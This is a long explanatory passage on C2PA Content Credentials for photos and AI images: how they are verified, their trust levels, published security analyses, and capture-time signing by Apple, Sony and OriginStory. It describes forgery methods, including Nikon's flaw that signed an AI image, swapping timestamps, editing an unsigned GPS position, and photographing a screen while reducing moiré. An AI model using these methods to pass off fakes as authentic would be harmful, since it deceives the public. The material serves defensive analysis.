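A reader can check the picture with the free Verify website or another tool. The steps below follow the order in the specification, though C2PA lets tools reorder several of them.

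1. The tool looks for manifests inside the file. If it finds none, it can follow a link in the file's metadata or in the web server's response, or look for a separate manifest with the same file name and the ending ".c2pa". It then picks out the active manifest, here the newspaper's.
2. It reads the claim and rejects the manifest if the claim is missing or lacks a required field.
3. It checks any timestamp and decides which date to use for the certificate.
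4. It follows the chain of certificates to an authority on its trust list, then uses the signer's public key to check that the signature fits the claim.
5. It checks whether the authority had revoked the certificate. The signing software may have stored the authority's answer in the manifest. The tool can also ask online, but this is optional because the request may reveal which file someone is checking.
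6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim. It rejects a standard manifest that has no hard binding or more than one, and any manifest with an assertion that the claim doesn't list.
7. It checks the manifests of the ingredients, here the cropped file and the camera's original, without comparing their hashes with a picture.
8. It hashes the web copy, skipping the exclusion range, and compares the result with the hard binding in the active manifest.

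The table shows how the check responds to several kinds of interference with the newspaper's file.

| What someone does | Result |
|---|---|
| Paints out a street sign but keeps the manifests | The picture's hash doesn't match |
| Changes the GPS position in the camera's manifest | The camera's manifest no longer matches the hash in the next one |
| Replaces the manifests with one signed under a home-made "Reuters" certificate | The signature fits, but no listed authority stands behind it |
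| Takes a screenshot | The tool finds no manifest |

A signer may also exclude parts of the file other than the manifest from the hash, such as ordinary photo metadata. Someone could then rewrite a caption there without breaking the hard binding. The tool reports these additional exclusions as information, not as a failure. C2PA recommends that signing software hash such metadata where possible and requires it to ensure that changes to excluded data cannot affect how the picture displays.

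### Valid, trusted or not found

The specification defines three levels for a manifest, and each includes the one before. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the standard. A valid manifest is also unchanged since signing, and was signed while its certificate was in force and not revoked. A trusted manifest also has a certificate that traces back to an authority on one of the checking tool's trust lists.

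These levels describe the manifest, which can be in order even when the picture has changed. The specification therefore has a separate term, "valid asset", for a file whose content also matches the hard binding. C2PA's guidance for organisations combines the manifest and content checks in simpler messages. In that guidance, "valid" means that nobody has tampered with the credential or the content, though the signer may not be on the C2PA Trust List. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list.

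A forger's picture signed with the home-made "Reuters" certificate can be "valid" if the certificate meets the technical requirements, because the signature matches the file and the file has not changed since signing. Only the "trusted" result requires a certificate from a listed authority, so "valid" alone does not show that Reuters signed the picture.

Whether a credential counts as "trusted" also depends on the checking tool. A tool can accept trust lists other than C2PA's own, and users can keep their own list of signers they know personally. So a newsroom might see a regular contributor's picture as trusted while the public Verify website shows it only as valid.

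If the manifest is invalid, C2PA recommends that tools hide its contents. A tool that shows the contents anyway has to warn the user that they can't be attributed to the signer. An invalid result doesn't show what caused the failure. A mismatched hash may result from forgery, from software resizing the picture, or from somebody attaching the wrong manifest.

The message "no Content Credentials found" means that the verification tool found no credentials to check. According to the guidance, the file either did not come from a conforming tool or lost its credentials during handling. A photographer may also have left the camera's signing feature off. The guidance recommends caution with such files, though many are genuine photographs.

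### What the signature asserts

A trusted result for the newspaper's picture establishes that a listed authority issued a certificate for the publishing software, and that this software signed this manifest and these bytes. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware that made the manifest. The vendor vouches for the created assertions, such as that the software resized the cropped picture. The signature does not identify the photographer, the agency or the newspaper.

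This has been the official model since version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024. That version introduced the C2PA Trust List for certificates that belong to hardware and software, and removed the fields that could identify people in earlier versions. C2PA calls the change a significant departure from previous versions.

A person or organisation can still add its name in an identity assertion, an optional statement with its own signature. The newspaper would use a credential it controls to sign a list of assertions in the manifest, including their hashes. Creator Assertions treats this as a trust signal independent of the software's signature. A reader who wants to know whether the newspaper published the picture also needs to check the identity assertion, because "trusted" applies only to the software.

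An ordinary Content Credential from a certified camera would have identified only the camera that took the picture of the graves in Minab. The Iranian media office would have needed an identity assertion to show that it had issued the picture.

Under C2PA's guiding principles, validation checks only whether provenance data is correctly formed, untampered and tied to the file. It does not judge whether the data is good or bad, or establish the truth of the scene. This applies even to created assertions. If the camera's clock is wrong, the manifest contains the wrong time but still has a valid signature.

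### From the interim list to the official one

Before 2026, the Verify website mostly relied on an Interim Trust List for early products. C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, so no new certificates can be added. Its replacement, the official C2PA Trust List, is part of the conformance programme and has a public policy that certificate authorities must follow.

Certificates on the old list stayed valid when it was frozen. Their owners can keep signing until the certificates expire, and C2PA will always treat content signed during a certificate's validity period as valid under the old trust model. After expiry, a signature needs a trusted timestamp to show that it was made during that period, so an early picture without one may stop passing the check even though nobody has altered it.

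C2PA also encourages tools to distinguish between credentials from the old system and those from certified products. The distinction matters to readers who see the word "trusted", because a certificate authority that joined the interim list in 2024 did not have to meet the requirements of the new policy.

### The conformance programme

C2PA launched the conformance programme on 4 June 2025. It covers products that create Content Credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they meet the requirements. C2PA then adds successful products to a public list.

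The programme also sets assurance levels, which C2PA calls security levels, for how well signing products protect the signing key, the picture and the assertions from interference. There were two levels at launch, and the higher one requires stronger, hardware-backed protection. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to *Raising the bar for trust*, an article from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which provides open-source tools for the standard.

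The certificate authority records the level in the certificate. According to C2PA, it considers both the product's design and the state of its security when it issues the certificate. If the checking tool displays the level, a reader can tell whether the key is in protected hardware or has weaker protection. The level does not describe the picture, and a certified product can still sign a misleading one.

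By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed certification, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warns buyers that there is a queue. Products can also implement the standard without certification, and their makers may simply state that they comply. The guidance recommends asking these vendors to show that other companies' tools recognise their credentials.

### Cameras, phones and AI generators that sign

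Several camera makers offered signing before the programme existed, so a camera that can sign may not have passed it. The following list comes from imgkey's *c2pa adoption status*, an anonymous web page and therefore a weak source.

| Camera | Signing since | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leica M11-P | October 2023 | On by default |
| Sony α1, α7R V and α9 III | 2024 | Available, with differences between models |
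| Canon EOS R5 Mark II | 2024 | Photographer has to switch it on |
| Nikon Z6 III | 2024 | Available again after a security flaw led to a suspension in 2025 |
| Fujifilm GFX series | 2025 | Beta test |

Samsung's Galaxy S25, from January 2025, was the first major flagship phone to sign Content Credentials, according to the page. Google's Pixel 10 is better documented because of its result in the conformance programme.

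AI generators use the same system. Adobe began adding Content Credentials to images from its Firefly generator in 2023, and OpenAI began adding them to ChatGPT's images in February 2024. A generator records that it created the file, adds an assertion that the content is AI-generated, names the tool, and signs the claim. If an editor then changes the image in a program that supports the standard, the generator's manifest becomes an ingredient, as the camera's did. A synthetic image can therefore be "trusted" in the same sense as the flood photograph, and a reader has to open the details to see whether a picture is synthetic.

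## How a valid credential can mislead

Attackers can misuse a Content Credential without breaking its cryptography. C2PA's *Security Considerations*, which lists the attacks its designers expect, assumes that attackers do not have the signing keys but can use signing software like any other customer. In September 2025, that access was enough to get a false picture signed.

### A camera that signed an AI image

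On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let registered owners of its Z6 III camera sign their pictures through the Nikon Authenticity Service. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture, could be used to sign a picture taken by a different camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, on the news site Nikon Rumors (2025).

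Over the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* describes the result as an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Horshack did not have to crack the camera's cryptography. The key stayed in the camera and the signature was mathematically correct, but the signed statement was false because the camera had never taken the picture.

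Later that month Nikon e-mailed registered users to say that it would stop issuing certificates and invalidate all those it had issued since launch, and that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Timestamps could not show which older signatures were reliable, because the flaw had existed since launch. Owners who had signed honest pictures therefore lost their proof, as Horshack did.

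Suspending the service stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. A camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which a forger had no reason to do. The checking tools therefore had to reject the pictures, but by default they did not look for revoked certificates. When Horshack switched that check on, the pug picture failed. Horshack asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to make the check the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

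The service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, include exposure and autofocus fixes but nothing about signing. So the anonymous web page that lists the Z6 III's signing function as available again appears to be wrong.

Phones have a similar weakness. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) demonstrated that someone who has compromised an Android phone can make it sign false images as genuine photographs. The signing key never leaves the phone's secure chip, so a thief cannot copy it to another machine, but the chip cannot check whether the data it signs came through the lens. In its September 2025 description of signing on the Pixel 10, Google wrote that the security of any claim depends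 on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security patches.

### An independent security analysis

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The others are Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor, who runs the photo-analysis service FotoForensics and has evaluated C2PA since 2021 (UMBC, 2026).

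The work included a formal analysis with a program called CPSA. Researchers who use it describe each party to a protocol, such as a camera, a timestamp authority or a checking tool, by the messages it sends and receives. In the program's model, an attacker can intercept, replay or replace any message but cannot break the cryptography. The program starts from one party's position, such as that of a tool that has just accepted a file, and works out how the other parties could have behaved. If the camera and the tool can end up with different dates for the same signature, the protocol does not guarantee the date.

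The team also ran altered files through real checking tools and studied the conformance programme's rules. They examined version 2.2 of the specification and version 0.1 of the programme, and in their summary they extend their criticism of the specification to versions 2.3 and 2.4. They judged the system against five goals, of which C2PA claims only the first two.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? |
|---|---|
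| Tools can detect tampering with the credentials | Yes |
| Tools can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges | Yes |
| The signing device and the checking tool agree on the timestamp | No |
| Tools with the same version and trust lists reach the same result | No |
| Tools can detect a change to any part of the file | No |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the goals they considered. However, none of their findings lets a forger change the visible picture in a signed photograph and keep its original signature valid. C2PA fails to achieve the two goals it claims mainly because a conforming tool may accept a signature made with a key known to be compromised.

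### Replaceable timestamps and revoked keys

A trusted timestamp covers the camera's signature and is added after signing, so the signature does not cover the timestamp. Someone who has the file can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a test image, and the Verify website displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

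Suppose the newspaper's flood picture has a timestamp of 10 June and somebody replaces that timestamp in October. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the present moment, so the replacement can make the picture look newer but not older. This could make the photographer's original look like a late copy. If the certificate authority had revoked the camera's certificate from September, a picture validly signed in June would also appear to date from after the revocation, and a tool that checked for revocation would reject it.

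The team proposes putting a timestamp in one of the signed assertions, so that removing it would invalidate the signature. The camera would have to obtain this timestamp before signing, so it would show the earliest time the signature could have been made. The ordinary timestamp would still show the latest possible time. A camera with no internet connection could not get the earlier timestamp.

Golaszewski and colleagues would require the revocation check, which is now optional. They would also let tools download the authority's whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals less about the file a person is checking than an online query does. The specification currently forbids such lists.

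One example is Horshack's pug image. Nikon reportedly revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, so even users who saw the correct result did not learn the reason for it.

Golaszewski and colleagues also object when tools disagree despite following the same version and using the same trust lists. They attribute the contradictions they found to missing information, such as a version number, and to overly permissive rules. Some contradictions were about whether an image was AI-generated, which is probably what most users want to know.

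### Locations, expiry and certification

The Pixel 10 Pro stored a picture's GPS position in an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash skips. The researchers changed the position in one picture, and the conforming tool Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. In a dispute like the one over the Minab graves, where people argued about which country was shown, the location would be the most useful item in the file.

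C2PA allows such exclusions partly so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues think additional signatures would handle this better. If the location had its own signature, for example, an owner could delete it, but nobody could change it unnoticed.

Some credentials also stop verifying with age. C2PA's *Security Considerations* describes manifests as verifiable indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate expires, but this depends on a trusted timestamp. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later on both the Verify website and Adobe's Inspect, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They point out that US rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep records of political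 advertisements for two years, so an archive could still be legally required to keep a file whose credential no longer verifies.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that the certification programme, which should catch careless products, relied largely on what makers reported about themselves. Nobody examined a product's source code or tested how it worked, and the programme set no security requirements for tools that check credentials. The researchers recommend independent audits.

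The criticism applies less well to signing products at the higher assurance level. Google writes that reaching this level requires evidence that is difficult to forge, and that its Pixel 10 system verifies several properties of the phone, starting with its hardware. Such evidence can reveal that a phone is in a bad state, but it does not prove that the app follows every rule in the specification.

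The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.3 kept the online revocation query optional and still let signing software exclude ordinary metadata from the hash. According to the team's summary, version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

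### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A manifest can also mislead when every tool works as intended, because the signer decides what to include. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested this with 500 images they generated with Stable Diffusion XL. They added an invisible watermark marking the images as AI-made, then signed copies with two different manifests. One recorded that an AI model had created the image, while the other recorded only an edit in a photo editor and gave no origin.

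The Verify website labelled the first version as AI-generated and the second as human-edited, with no mention of AI, although the pixels and the watermark were the same. In both cases it warned only that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. The website does not read watermarks, and watermark detectors do not read manifests, so both checks can pass while contradicting each other.

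Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested a check that combines the manifest with a watermark. They used Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in an image. A decoder reads the bits back and counts how many are correct. In an image without the watermark, about 128 should match by chance, rarely more than 24 above or below. The researchers counted the watermark as present if more than 75 per cent of the bits, or 192, matched.

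| Manifest | AI watermark | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | No evidence from either |
| None, or invalid | Found | AI-made, with no recorded history |
| Valid | Not found | Only the manifest to rely on |
| Valid, records AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | Contradiction |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. They included 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing, and even in the worst of these, about 90 per cent of the watermark bits were read correctly. But a perfect score was almost guaranteed once the watermark survived, because the rest of the check looks up the answer in the table. All the images were synthetic, so the test did not measure how often genuine signed photographs would produce a false contradiction.

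The watermark detector's false positive rate would matter a great deal. Suppose a picture agency receives 100,000 genuine signed photographs and 20 disguised AI images in a year, and the detector wrongly flags one genuine picture in 1,000. The joint check would flag the 20 AI images along with 100 genuine photographs. A contradiction between the credential and the watermark also doesn't show which one is wrong. A detector can flag real pictures, as Full Fact found with Google's, and a reversal attack can plant an AI watermark in a real picture.

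The check also depends on the generator having added a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. They also cite work on removing watermarks, including a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of them. An AI image without a watermark would pass the joint check as an ordinary signed picture, which Nemecek and colleagues consider more dangerous than a contradiction.

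Their experiment is less realistic in one respect. The researchers invented the photo editor named in the misleading manifest, so the record of the edit was false, and they signed the manifest themselves. They argue that someone could instead open a watermarked AI image in a program such as Adobe Photoshop, edit it lightly and export it with a credential that records the edit. They did not test this, but it would be harder to object to because every statement in the manifest would be true. The manifest would only omit the image's origin, and viewers might assume that it was taken with a camera.

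A checking tool could reduce this risk by displaying "origin not recorded" wherever a history starts with an edit. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that the specification could also require signing programs to check for a watermark before signing.

### C2PA's case

C2PA never offered its credentials as proof that a picture is true. Its designers listed a camera correctly signing a photograph of a television screen among the attacks that exploit human assumptions. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app now has a "How this was made" panel for pictures, video and sound, which shows the attached history but does not judge whether the file is real. Google also states in its help pages for Google Photos that credentials do not tell users whether a photo is real or fake.

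Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA's supporters, in promotional material and public statements, have sometimes promised more than the technology delivers. A warning on a help page is also easy to miss, because people look at the panel instead. A user who reads there that a camera took the picture may not ask how the phone determined that.

C2PA can also reply that revocation and the conformance programme exist to contain such failures. Revocation partly worked in the Nikon case. Nikon learned of the flaw within days of the launch, and Horshack's picture failed validation once a tool checked for revocation.

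Content Credentials rely on a decades-old model of certificate authorities and trust lists. C2PA (2025) cites the lists behind secure websites, Adobe's signed documents and European electronic signatures as evidence that the model works. The comparison is fair for the cryptography but weaker for cameras. A website's owner has good reason to guard the certificate's key, because the certificate protects the owner against impostors. A camera's certificate also has to protect the public against the camera's owner, who can tamper with the device in private with no time limit.

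### Which faults can be repaired

Most of the faults in the specification have known repairs, but several would leave a smaller problem behind.

| Fault | Repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Optional revocation check | Make it compulsory | Someone must first notice the misuse |
| Replaceable timestamp | Put one in a signed assertion | Offline cameras cannot obtain it |
| Changeable location | Sign the location | The device may have recorded the wrong place |
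| Expired credentials | Add a trusted timestamp before expiry | Old files without one stay unverifiable |
| Contradictory tools | Stricter rules and independent tests | Tools with different trust lists still differ |
| Missing AI disclosure | Look for a watermark before signing | Many generators add none |

C2PA and the toolmakers can make these repairs without the co-operation of people in the field. Fixing a compromised device requires the co-operation of its owner, who may be the forger. Nikon can correct its multiple-exposure mode, and Google can patch a phone's operating system, but owners who want to sign false pictures will avoid the update. A certificate authority could refuse new certificates to unpatched phones, though that would not help against a flaw nobody has reported. Horshack and Buchanan published what they found, but a forger would keep such a flaw secret.

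Revocation is also a poor remedy when a flaw affects a whole model. Suppose a million people own a phone with such a flaw, each phone has its own certificate, and 50 owners sign false pictures. If investigators identify five of them, the authority can revoke five certificates and leave 45 forgers with valid ones. It can also revoke all the certificates and take working credentials from 999,950 honest people, as Nikon did on a smaller scale. C2PA's threat model includes the possibility that the public will tire of repeated forgeries and abandon the system, which would let forgers return to their old methods.

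How much this matters depends on who holds the device. A newspaper that issues cameras to its staff knows its photographers, who would risk their jobs by signing a fake. The main dangers for those pictures are the repairable ones, and the advice of Golaszewski and colleagues to keep C2PA out of journalism seems too strict, as long as the newspaper checks for revocation and keeps its own record of dates. Their advice fits a picture from a stranger's phone much better, since the stranger may have a reason to forge it and control of the device that signed it.

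## Signing a physical measurement at the moment of capture

Content Credentials from a stranger's phone are hard to trust because the owner may control the software that handles a picture before the phone signs it. Some designers respond by signing a physical trace closer to the moment of capture. One component of the device measures something hard to fake, such as the light falling on a sensor or the movement of a speaker's chest, and signs the measurement before other software can change it.

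The idea of signing a measurement at capture is older than the products that do it. In 2022 Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford, worked on a prototype with the phone maker HTC. According to Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022), the ideal place for signing is a cryptographic processor inside the capture device, which never reveals its keys and signs only data that arrives by a fixed route. Few professional cameras had such a chip at the time.

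### Photographing a screen

Signing at the moment of capture does not help against recapture. A forger can photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor with a signing camera and get a signature that correctly records a capture. This may take only a good monitor, a tripod and a dark room, and it requires much less skill than Horshack's trick with the Nikon or breaking into a phone's operating system.

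Photographing a screen leaves marks in the image because the screen and the sensor are both grids. Suppose each screen pixel covers 1.1 sensor pixels. Eleven sensor pixels then span ten screen pixels, so the grids move out of alignment and back again every eleven sensor pixels. This produces faint banding called moiré. A forger can weaken it by moving the camera, putting the lens slightly out of focus or photographing a high-quality print instead.

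Brightness is harder to imitate. A white wall in midday sun has a luminance of roughly 28,000 candelas per square metre, compared with about 300 for an ordinary monitor. A camera therefore needs some 90 times as much exposure to photograph the wall on the monitor as to photograph the wall itself. If the exposure settings are part of the signed record, a photo of a sunny street taken with the exposure for a dim room should raise suspicion. A forger can easily avoid this check by faking an indoor or night scene.

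Sam Gregory, who has worked at the human rights organisation WITNESS on apps that human rights workers and journalists use to take verifiable pictures, writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that such apps have checked for photographed screens for some time. These checks have the same weakness as detectors that look for AI flaws, because a clean result may only mean that the forger was careful.

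Re-recording a loudspeaker is the equivalent for sound, and copy-typing for text. The four designs below differ in how directly they address this problem.

| Design | Physical measurement | Place of signing | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Reference Image | Light on each pixel | The image sensor, then Apple's cloud | On sale since September 2026 |
| Sony Camera Verify | Light, plus the depth of the scene | The camera | Beta version in 2025 |
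| OriginStory | Sound, plus movement of the lungs and vocal folds | The microphone | Prototype |
| Witnessd | Timing of keystrokes | The writer's computer | Software that its designer described in a 2026 paper |

### Pixels signed inside the sensor

Apple (2026) explained the design of Apple Reference Image in a technical paper on its security blog on 15 September, three days before the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max went on sale. The paper begins with a weakness in other signing cameras, which sign a picture only after software has taken the sensor's raw values, filled in missing colours, reduced noise and compressed the result. Before the picture is signed, an attacker can change it by controlling the operating system or by feeding false data into the connection between the sensor and the processor.

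Signing only the raw values would not be enough either, because they are not a viewable picture and the viewer would have to trust whatever software turned them into one. Apple therefore makes a "digital negative" on the phone and develops it in the cloud.

When the photographer chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its firmware cannot alter the pixel values. The sensor signs these values immediately after capture, along with the metadata it produces. The private key never leaves the sensor. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its key pair when it first starts up on the factory line, and that Apple certifies only the public key.

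The Secure Enclave, the phone's separate security chip, signs a few values that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length, the exposure and the limits of the digital zoom. Rechsteiner (2026) adds in *«Apple Reference Image»*, an article for the Swiss site macprime, that a factory record links the keys of the sensor and the Enclave, so a later check can confirm that both came from the same phone.

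The phone establishes the capture time with signed tokens from Apple's timestamp service, not with its own clock. It requests a token every 15 minutes on average, keeps the latest one, and requests another after the picture. If a token arrives at 14:00, the photographer takes the picture at 14:09 and the next token arrives at 14:10, Apple guarantees a capture time between 14:00 and 14:10. For a picture taken while the phone is offline from 9:00 to 21:00, the window grows to twelve hours. Rechsteiner reports that when the earlier token cannot be verified, Apple uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before that date.

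Golaszewski and colleagues had proposed adding a signed earliest capture time to C2PA, but an offline camera cannot obtain one. Apple addresses this by accepting a wider window of possible capture times. Even a window of months would refute a claim like the one about the Minab graves, in which someone said a 2026 photograph was taken during the pandemic.

The negative stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it, when the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data without Apple being able to see it. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the components belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is approved, and then produce a JPEG. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG. The photographer gets an ordinary photo,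 which anyone can edit, and a fixed reference image to compare it with.

The final signature combines two schemes, and a forger would have to break both. One is RSA with a 3,072-bit number, about 925 decimal digits long. A large quantum computer could in theory break RSA, so Apple adds ML-DSA-87, which relies on a different mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

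### The trace behind Apple's signature

Apple's cloud also checks whether the negative is physically plausible. A neural network gives each negative a confidence score, based on whether the data has the characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. If a series of pictures from one camera drifts too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke everything that sensor has taken, Gregory explains.

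This is a test of a trace, and it has the usual uncertainty. Gregory describes the score as a probabilistic layer alongside a pass-or-fail check. Apple keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing them would help forgers. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure how often the model is wrong.

The score should help against data that never came from a sensor, but there is no obvious reason it would stop recapture, because a photographed monitor produces real sensor data with all the right characteristics. Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor" is literally true even of a photographed screen. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that the technical paper does not specify whether the fraud analysis also looks for photographed screens.

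People who rely on a reference image have to trust Apple to certify the sensors, issue the time tokens, run the servers, sign the result and decide what to revoke. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's statement that experts can examine the software that develops the negative, and Rechsteiner adds that a tamper-proof public log records every version Apple uses. The inside of an image sensor is much harder to inspect. No independent team appears to have published an attack on the system or a full audit of it, so Apple's claim that it withstands a compromised phone still lacks independent confirmation.

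If that claim holds, signing in the sensor would stop the attack that Buchanan demonstrated on Android phones, since false pixels inserted by the operating system would carry no sensor signature. It would also make the Nikon flaw much harder to reproduce, because nothing could blend another image into the frame before the sensor signs it.

### Objections to Apple's design

Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the problem of photographed screens almost at once, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). They also questioned whether the system suits identity checks, and pointed out that its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The concern about identity checks seems well founded, because a bank that asks a customer for a reference image of a passport would learn only that an iPhone photographed something that looked like a passport.

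Readers commenting on *Apple's Verified Photography System*, a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), also worried about depending on a single company. One wrote that Apple, rather than the photographer, would now vouch for the picture. Another feared that someone might declare a journalist's phone compromised, or actually compromise it, so that none of its pictures would be trusted.

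The fear of mass revocation is speculative, but the design does give Apple the power to do it. Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, which it needs to revoke a sensor's pictures. Keeping the record private protects photographers but also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a mass revocation was justified. A photographer's best protection, especially if they expect a serious dispute, is probably to keep the negative, because it has the sensor's own signature and the developed image has only Apple's. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it.

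Schneier also writes that the system can show that several images came from the same iPhone. Apple's paper instead requires that an outsider not be able to tell whether two reference images came from the same device, and a commenter pointed out the conflict. Apple's choice protects a witness in danger, but a photographer trying to prove ownership of a whole series would want the images linked.

The photographer also has to turn the mode on beforehand, because nobody can add a sensor signature to an ordinary photograph later. The system therefore works best for people who expect their photographs to be challenged, such as a reporter documenting damage to a building. A bystander who grabs a phone as a missile lands will probably use the normal camera. If reference images become common, sceptics may ask why that bystander has none.

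Device and region further limit who can use the mode. It works only with the main camera of the two Pro models, which start at $1,199 in the United States. Apple (2026) stated in the footnotes to its launch announcement that the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners would be unable to capture reference images at launch, although people there could develop and view them.

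Gregory nevertheless welcomes the system as serious engineering. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a developer of privacy tools, began work on apps for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago and urged phone makers to build the function into every camera. Gregory regards Apple's method as the most reliable yet for showing that a photo is real, and also praises it for separating trust in a picture from the identity of its maker and for planning for failure. Having wanted such a feature for years may make Gregory more favourable, but Gregory also helped to draw up C2PA's principles and has no obvious reason to prefer a rival design. The praise is fair for the path from the sensor to the file, but the system leaves the same gap as before between the world and the sensor.

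### Depth as a test for flat screens

Sony's Camera Verify service addresses that gap by using signed pictures that also contain depth data from the sensor, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. The depth data should show objects at many distances in a picture of a street, but a flat surface in a picture of a monitor.

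A camera can measure depth through a single lens, as many autofocus systems do, because the left and right edges of the lens see the scene from slightly different positions. Near and far objects therefore shift against each other between the two views. For subjects much farther away than the focal length, the shift on the sensor is approximately:

d = A × f × (1/near − 1/far)

Here A is the width of the lens opening, f is the focal length, and "near" and "far" are the distances to two objects, all in millimetres. Sony's exact method may differ, but this geometry applies to any measurement made through one lens. The table applies the formula to a 50-millimetre lens with a 25-millimetre opening and a sensor whose pixels are 0.005 millimetres wide.

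| Scene | Near and far points | Shift on the sensor | Shift in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face in front of a wall | 2 m and 4 m | 0.31 mm | About 60 |
| A monitor facing the camera | 0.5 m and 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| One-metre mounds of earth, from 100 m above | 99 m and 100 m | 0.00013 mm | About 0.03 |

The face and the monitor are easy to tell apart. The mounds seen from the air are almost as flat as the monitor, so a genuine aerial picture like the one of the Minab graves could not pass such a test. The check should therefore have a separate result for scenes too distant to judge, and users would need to know that this result doesn't imply the picture is fake. The check should also look for any flat surface, tilted or not, because the two edges of an angled monitor are at different distances from the camera.

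A forger might try to add some depth by printing the people and the background separately and standing the cut-outs at different distances from the camera. A good check would detect that each figure was flat. Staging the scene with real actors is even simpler, and no depth measurement can detect it.

Anyone checking a picture has to trust Sony's camera software to measure the depth correctly and keep the signing key safe. As with the Nikon, a flaw in some unusual shooting mode might let false data through. The beta covered still pictures from a limited set of cameras, including the A7 IV with updated firmware, and Sony planned to extend it to video after autumn 2025. There seem to be no published independent tests of how many photographed screens the depth check catches or how many real scenes it rejects, though Digital Camera World calls the system tamper-proof.

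### A microphone with a radar

The breath detectors tested in Florida and Brno analyzed only the finished recording. OriginStory, a prototype from a team at Arizona State University, measures the speaker's body while the microphone records the voice. In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission named it one of the winners of a contest for ideas to counter voice cloning.

A radar sensor sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. If the reflecting surface moves, the returning wave arrives slightly earlier or later, which changes its phase, its position in the wave's repeating cycle. The wave travels out and back, so the change is:

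phase change in degrees = 720 × movement ÷ wavelength

Small radars often work at around 60 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 5 millimetres. If the speaker's chest moves 5 millimetres during a breath, the phase changes by 720 degrees. If the skin over the larynx vibrates by a hundredth of a millimetre, the phase changes by only 1.4 degrees, but the vibration repeats more than a hundred times a second, so a sensor can separate it from the slower movement of breathing.

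The device can then compare these movements with the sound. If the microphone picks up a voice with a pitch of 120 cycles a second, the radar should show the throat vibrating 120 times a second at the same moments. The chest should sink while the person talks and rise between phrases. A loudspeaker playing a cloned voice has neither a throat nor a chest, so a recording of it should fail this check. If the sound and the movements match, the device marks the recording as human speech at the source.

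Signing a physical measurement at capture would also work against voice conversion, which breath analysis handles badly. Software that altered the voice after the microphone signed it would break the signature, and converted speech played through a loudspeaker would have no matching body to measure.

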